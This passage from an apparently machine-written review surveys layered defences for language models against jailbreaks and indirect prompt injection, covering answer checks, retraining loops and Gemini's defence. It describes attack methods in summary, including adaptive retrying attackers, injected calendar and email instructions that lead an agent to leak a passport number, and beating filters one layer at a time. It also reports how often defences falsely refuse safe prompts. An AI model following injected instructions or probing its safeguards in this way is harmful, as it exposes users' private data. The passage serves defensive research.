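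Choosing parts that complement each other helped only a little. Feature squeezing combines a reduction in colour depth, which removes small changes to many pixels, with smoothing, which removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, an attack on the combination had to change images 23% more than an attack on colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it needed a smaller change, 0.60 compared with 0.95 for colour reduction alone. An image that fools the combination should usually fool either part, so the attack on colour reduction alone was probably far from the best possible. In another defence, many classifiers trained on different groups of digits vote on the label. Voting raised the necessary change by 81% over a single classifier, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The experiments used about 100 images from each dataset, enough to show that the combinations fail but too few to measure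 the gains precisely.

### Checking the request and the answer

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defence that combines changes to the prompt with a check on the answer. Before the model answers, the system marks the user's message as data and adds a reminder of the model's safety rules. Afterwards, the same model rereads its answer in a new context without the user's message, so an attacker cannot use that message to argue with the check as they can with the instructions in the prompt. If the model judges the answer harmful, the system replaces it with a refusal.

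The fixed test used one prepared prompt for each of 300 harmful requests. In the adaptive test, a second language model wrote its own prompts, read the replies and had up to ten attempts at each request. False refusals were counted on 250 safe prompts worded like harmful ones.

| Defence | Qwen: fixed prompts | Qwen: ten attempts | Qwen: safe prompts refused | Llama: fixed prompts | Llama: ten attempts | Llama: safe prompts refused |
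|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Marking as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence had the lowest attack success rate throughout, but on Qwen that rate rose from 9.7% to 45.0% once the attacker could try again. The defence also roughly doubled false refusals on Qwen, from 9.6% to 19.6%, though ordinary traffic would trigger far fewer because the test prompts are meant to provoke refusals. The refusal rate on 200 openly unsafe prompts rose only from 88.5% to 90.0%. The defence's value therefore lies in stopping jailbreaks, since for plainly worded requests it brought more false refusals and no measurable benefit.

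If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.097)^{10}\approx 64\%.$$

The measured figure is 45%, which might seem odd for an attacker who can also learn from failure. The likeliest explanation is that the requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them never succeed and the other half succeed 19.4% of the time. The average for one attempt is still 9.7%, but after ten attempts the attacker has succeeded on

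$$\tfrac12\big(1-0.806^{10}\big)\approx 44\%$$

of the requests. The real spread is surely less simple than that. Successive attempts by the same attacking model also resemble one another, so ten of them are worth less than ten independent ones. The undefended model shows the same pattern more strongly. Ten independent tries at 34% would succeed on 98% of requests, and the attacker managed 74.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed likewise found that two separate runs of one attack on an undefended model tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62.

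The attacker seems to have gained little from reading the replies. In a smaller test on 100 requests, it defeated the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it was told only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the rise from the fixed test came from trying again, and the attacker had only ten attempts per request, so an attacker with more attempts would do better than 45%.

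Most of the gain over a single defence came from checking the answer. On Qwen's fixed prompts, the attack success rate was 20.3% with the message marked as data, 18.3% with the reminder added, and 9.7% with the answer check added as well. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the two instructions fail together because both depend on the model obeying them. They report that 73% of the requests that got past the marking under adaptive attack also got past the reminder. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so the overlap would be about 60% even if the two failed independently.

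The answer check caused 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama, and the instructions in the prompt caused the rest. Using the answer check alone might therefore keep much of the protection with fewer false refusals, but the study did not test this. The check depends on the model's ability to recognise harm in its own writing. On Llama, the full defence was not clearly better than the reminder alone, since the difference between 16.3% and 11.7% could be due to chance.

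To spare harmless requests, the first version of the defence scored each prompt with a classifier and applied its protections only to those that looked risky. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and those 116 produced 73% of the successful attacks. This design failed about 79 times on the fixed prompts, so roughly 58 of the cleared requests succeeded, or one in two. Without any defence, the model failed on only about one in three of all the requests. The model apparently tends to miss the same harmful requests as the classifier, so this design removed the protection where the model most needed it.

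Classifier cascades carry the same risk, because the second stage never receives what the first stage clears. They work only if the first stage flags inputs readily enough to miss very few attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues instead applied both layers to every request.

### Hiding which layer responded

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that a pipeline of safeguards can stop every conventional attack and still fail most of the time against an attack designed for layered systems. The researchers' pipeline was smaller than a commercial one, but they let it flag 15% of harmless requests, far more than a real service could tolerate.

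One recommendation for developers is not to reveal which component blocked a request. Refusals should look the same and take the same time whether they come from the input filter, the model or the output filter. Suppose an attacker needs ten tries on average to get past each of two independent layers. Getting past both at once then takes about 100 tries (10 × 10), but an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request may be able to defeat them one at a time, in about 20 (10 + 10).

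McKenzie and colleagues also recommend keeping the models used as filters separate from any model the public can use, because attackers could otherwise practise on the public one. They want developers to test the whole pipeline with attacks designed to get past several layers, since ordinary attacks may fail only because they weren't designed for a pipeline.

Bayoumi and colleagues doubt that less informative refusals will help much, because their attacker did well without reading the replies. But that attacker faced a defence that could be beaten by repeated tries. Feedback would probably help an attacker much more against a pipeline that blocks nearly every blind attempt.

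### Retraining the filter after each attack

However many layers a system has, attackers can keep searching for what it misses. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed accepting that some new jailbreaks will succeed and closing each one quickly:

1. The developer observes a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the technique and writes up to 1,000 variants that apply it to other harmful requests.
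3. The developer retrains the input filter on these variants and on ordinary harmless requests, then sets the threshold so that the filter refuses no more than before.

Tests of the method covered six kinds of jailbreak and three language models, each guarded by Meta's Llama Guard 2. After a single example of each kind, the retrained filter reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on further attacks of the same kind. On unseen altered versions, such as attacks using a different code, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Much of the reduction came from the generated variants. Across both sets, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the developer retrained on the observed examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when the training also included 1,000 variants of each.

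Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, so the 15-fold reduction comes from a static evaluation in which no attacker probed the retrained filter and tried again. They acknowledge that someone who knows about the loop may design attacks around it.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) explains why the variants matter so much. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, the defender comes across them at random, and each repair stops only the attack observed. The expected number of observations before the defender has repaired everything is

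$$N\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1N\right).$$

For 1,000 attacks, the formula gives about 7,500 observations, because towards the end the defender has already seen nearly every attack that arrives. If the same attacks exploit only ten equally common weaknesses and each repair closes a whole weakness, it gives about 29. PatchPro's patches are each tied to one stored image, so they are close to the slower first case. A real attacker can also invent attacks that are not on the list, and a weakness that is rarely exploited may stay open for a long time even if one repair would close it.

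*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later tested the loop over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels for the new requests, without human labelling, reduced the misses from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

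Retraining a detector on its own labels works while jailbreaks change gradually. But if the detector labels a wholly new kind of attack as harmless, it will then train on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combines the jailbreak with other harmful questions and checks whether the model answers them. The monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. However, it found some new attacks that the detector had missed. All these figures are for attackers who do not adapt to the detector.

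*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) is a filter that retrains on unfamiliar prompts. In tests, two updates were enough for it to learn jailbreaks based on a fixed template, but it needed more for attacks in encoded text or in Zulu.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter from the Chinese security company Sangfor that has relied mainly on automated retraining since April 2026. For each new threat, language models write about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new subject, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the subject entirely. The system then retrains the filter from its original base model on everything kept from earlier rounds, and releases it only if it handles the new threat well and has not become much worse at handling the old ones.

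A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that write the examples are also weak in such languages. The company chooses what counts as a threat, and one of the six published cases is "territorial-sovereignty misinformation", so the system can be used to enforce political rules as quickly as safety rules.

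Repairs depend on noticing the first successful attack. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains only when a prompt looks unusual. Two kinds of misinformation used ordinary language, so AdaptiveGuard didn't flag them and never learned to block them. At Sangfor, people confirm every new threat before retraining starts, partly to stop attackers from feeding the system false examples. The 16 to 24 hours are also counted only from when the company finds the threat.

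If an attack succeeds $r$ times a day, the number of successes before the repair is

$$r\,(T_{\text{detect}}+T_{\text{repair}}).$$

In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds 50 times a day, and the developer takes ten days to notice it and three more to repair the filter, so the attack succeeds 650 times in total. Cutting the repair time to one day would reduce the total to 550, while noticing the attack in five days would reduce it to 400. Faster retraining therefore has limited value if the developer notices the attack late.

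Peng and colleagues point out that the loop works best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker must use the jailbreak for a long time to achieve anything. If one answer can cause serious harm, the repair comes too late to prevent it.

### Google's defence of Gemini

Google combined retraining Gemini with defences outside the model, and tested both with attacks adapted to them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that reads a user's email or calendar, where an attacker has planted instructions to send out private information such as a passport number.

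To make training data, Google DeepMind ran automated attacks on simulated conversations and kept the injections that worked. To get examples of the right behaviour, it added a warning to the prompt, let the model answer again, and used a classifier to keep only the answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's. It then trained Gemini 2.5 on these examples. The model ranked alongside other leading models in users' ratings, so the training did no obvious harm, although the report doesn't compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without them.

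On 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 itself gave a much less favourable picture:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (plain language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
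| Actor-Critic (plain language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search (strings of random tokens) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated attacks made of random tokens but had much less effect on attacks written in plain language. The training data covered the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may be why TAP still succeeded so often on the calendar. The tests also used the same attack methods as the training, so an unfamiliar method might succeed even more often.

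Shi and colleagues tested eight external defences on Gemini 2.0. A filter that flags improbable text, set to flag 1% of harmless data, left the best attack with a success rate of over 90%, because attacks in plain language do not look improbable. Separate models that judged whether an injection had occurred did only moderately well. The most effective defence was the warning used to make the training data. It comes after the untrusted text and tells the model not to reveal private information. With this warning, the TAP attack had a success rate of 10.8% on the calendar task.

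Combining the warning with Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. Most of the reduction came from the warning, since the trained model failed 94.6% of the time without it. The training seems to explain the further drop from 10.8% to 6.2%, but Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the training's effect.

The 6.2% figure may not hold up in wider use. The warning blocks legitimate requests to share private information, and Shi and colleagues think it is probably too closely fitted to a test in which the attacker needs only one extra action. It also resembles Prompt Sandwiching, which did little to stop the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. Google's team considers training necessary but insufficient, and recommends adding system-level protection such as CaMeL.

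### Which layers are worth adding

A new layer is useful to the extent that it catches attacks the existing layers miss, and its accuracy on its own is a poor guide to this. For each set of three judges out of four, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three let through but an added layer caught. Across the four sets, the fixed rules caught 86 such actions and a fourth judge caught 22. These counts treat referrals to a human reviewer as misses. When Yang treated them as catches, the rules caught 31 and the fourth judge caught 21. Extra rules for cloud services lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught none of the harmful actions that the judges had let through.

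Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Without any safeguard, their main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. A guard classifier reduced this to 3%, and a method that compares the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%. The other five had no clear effect when tested one at a time. One of these, a probe, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attacks, because the attacker could check its verdict and adjust. But a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget got past the guard classifier 19% of the time.

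The whole stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from the separate measurements. Some of the prompts came from a collection designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would be refused less often. But five of the seven layers seem to have contributed mainly to these refusals, and a developer could probably remove those layers with little loss of protection against the attacks tested.

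The best-supported additions use information that the existing layers lack, or act at a different point. Checking the answer helps when the existing filter checks only the request. Fixed rules help a language-model judge, at least until attackers write inputs that evade them. CaMeL's restrictions on an agent's actions still hold after an injection has compromised the model, so they add protection that better training cannot. Retraining adds protection over time if the developer finds new attacks early. Another instruction in the same prompt, or another judge reading the same text, mostly adds false refusals and computation.

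Tests of separate filters and repairs do not reliably show how well they work together. Wherever Alotaibi and Ahmed had enough data to compare, attacks on the combined system succeeded more often than expected from the separate results. To measure what a layer contributes, a developer has to test the whole system under attack, both with and without that layer, and let the attacker adapt each time.
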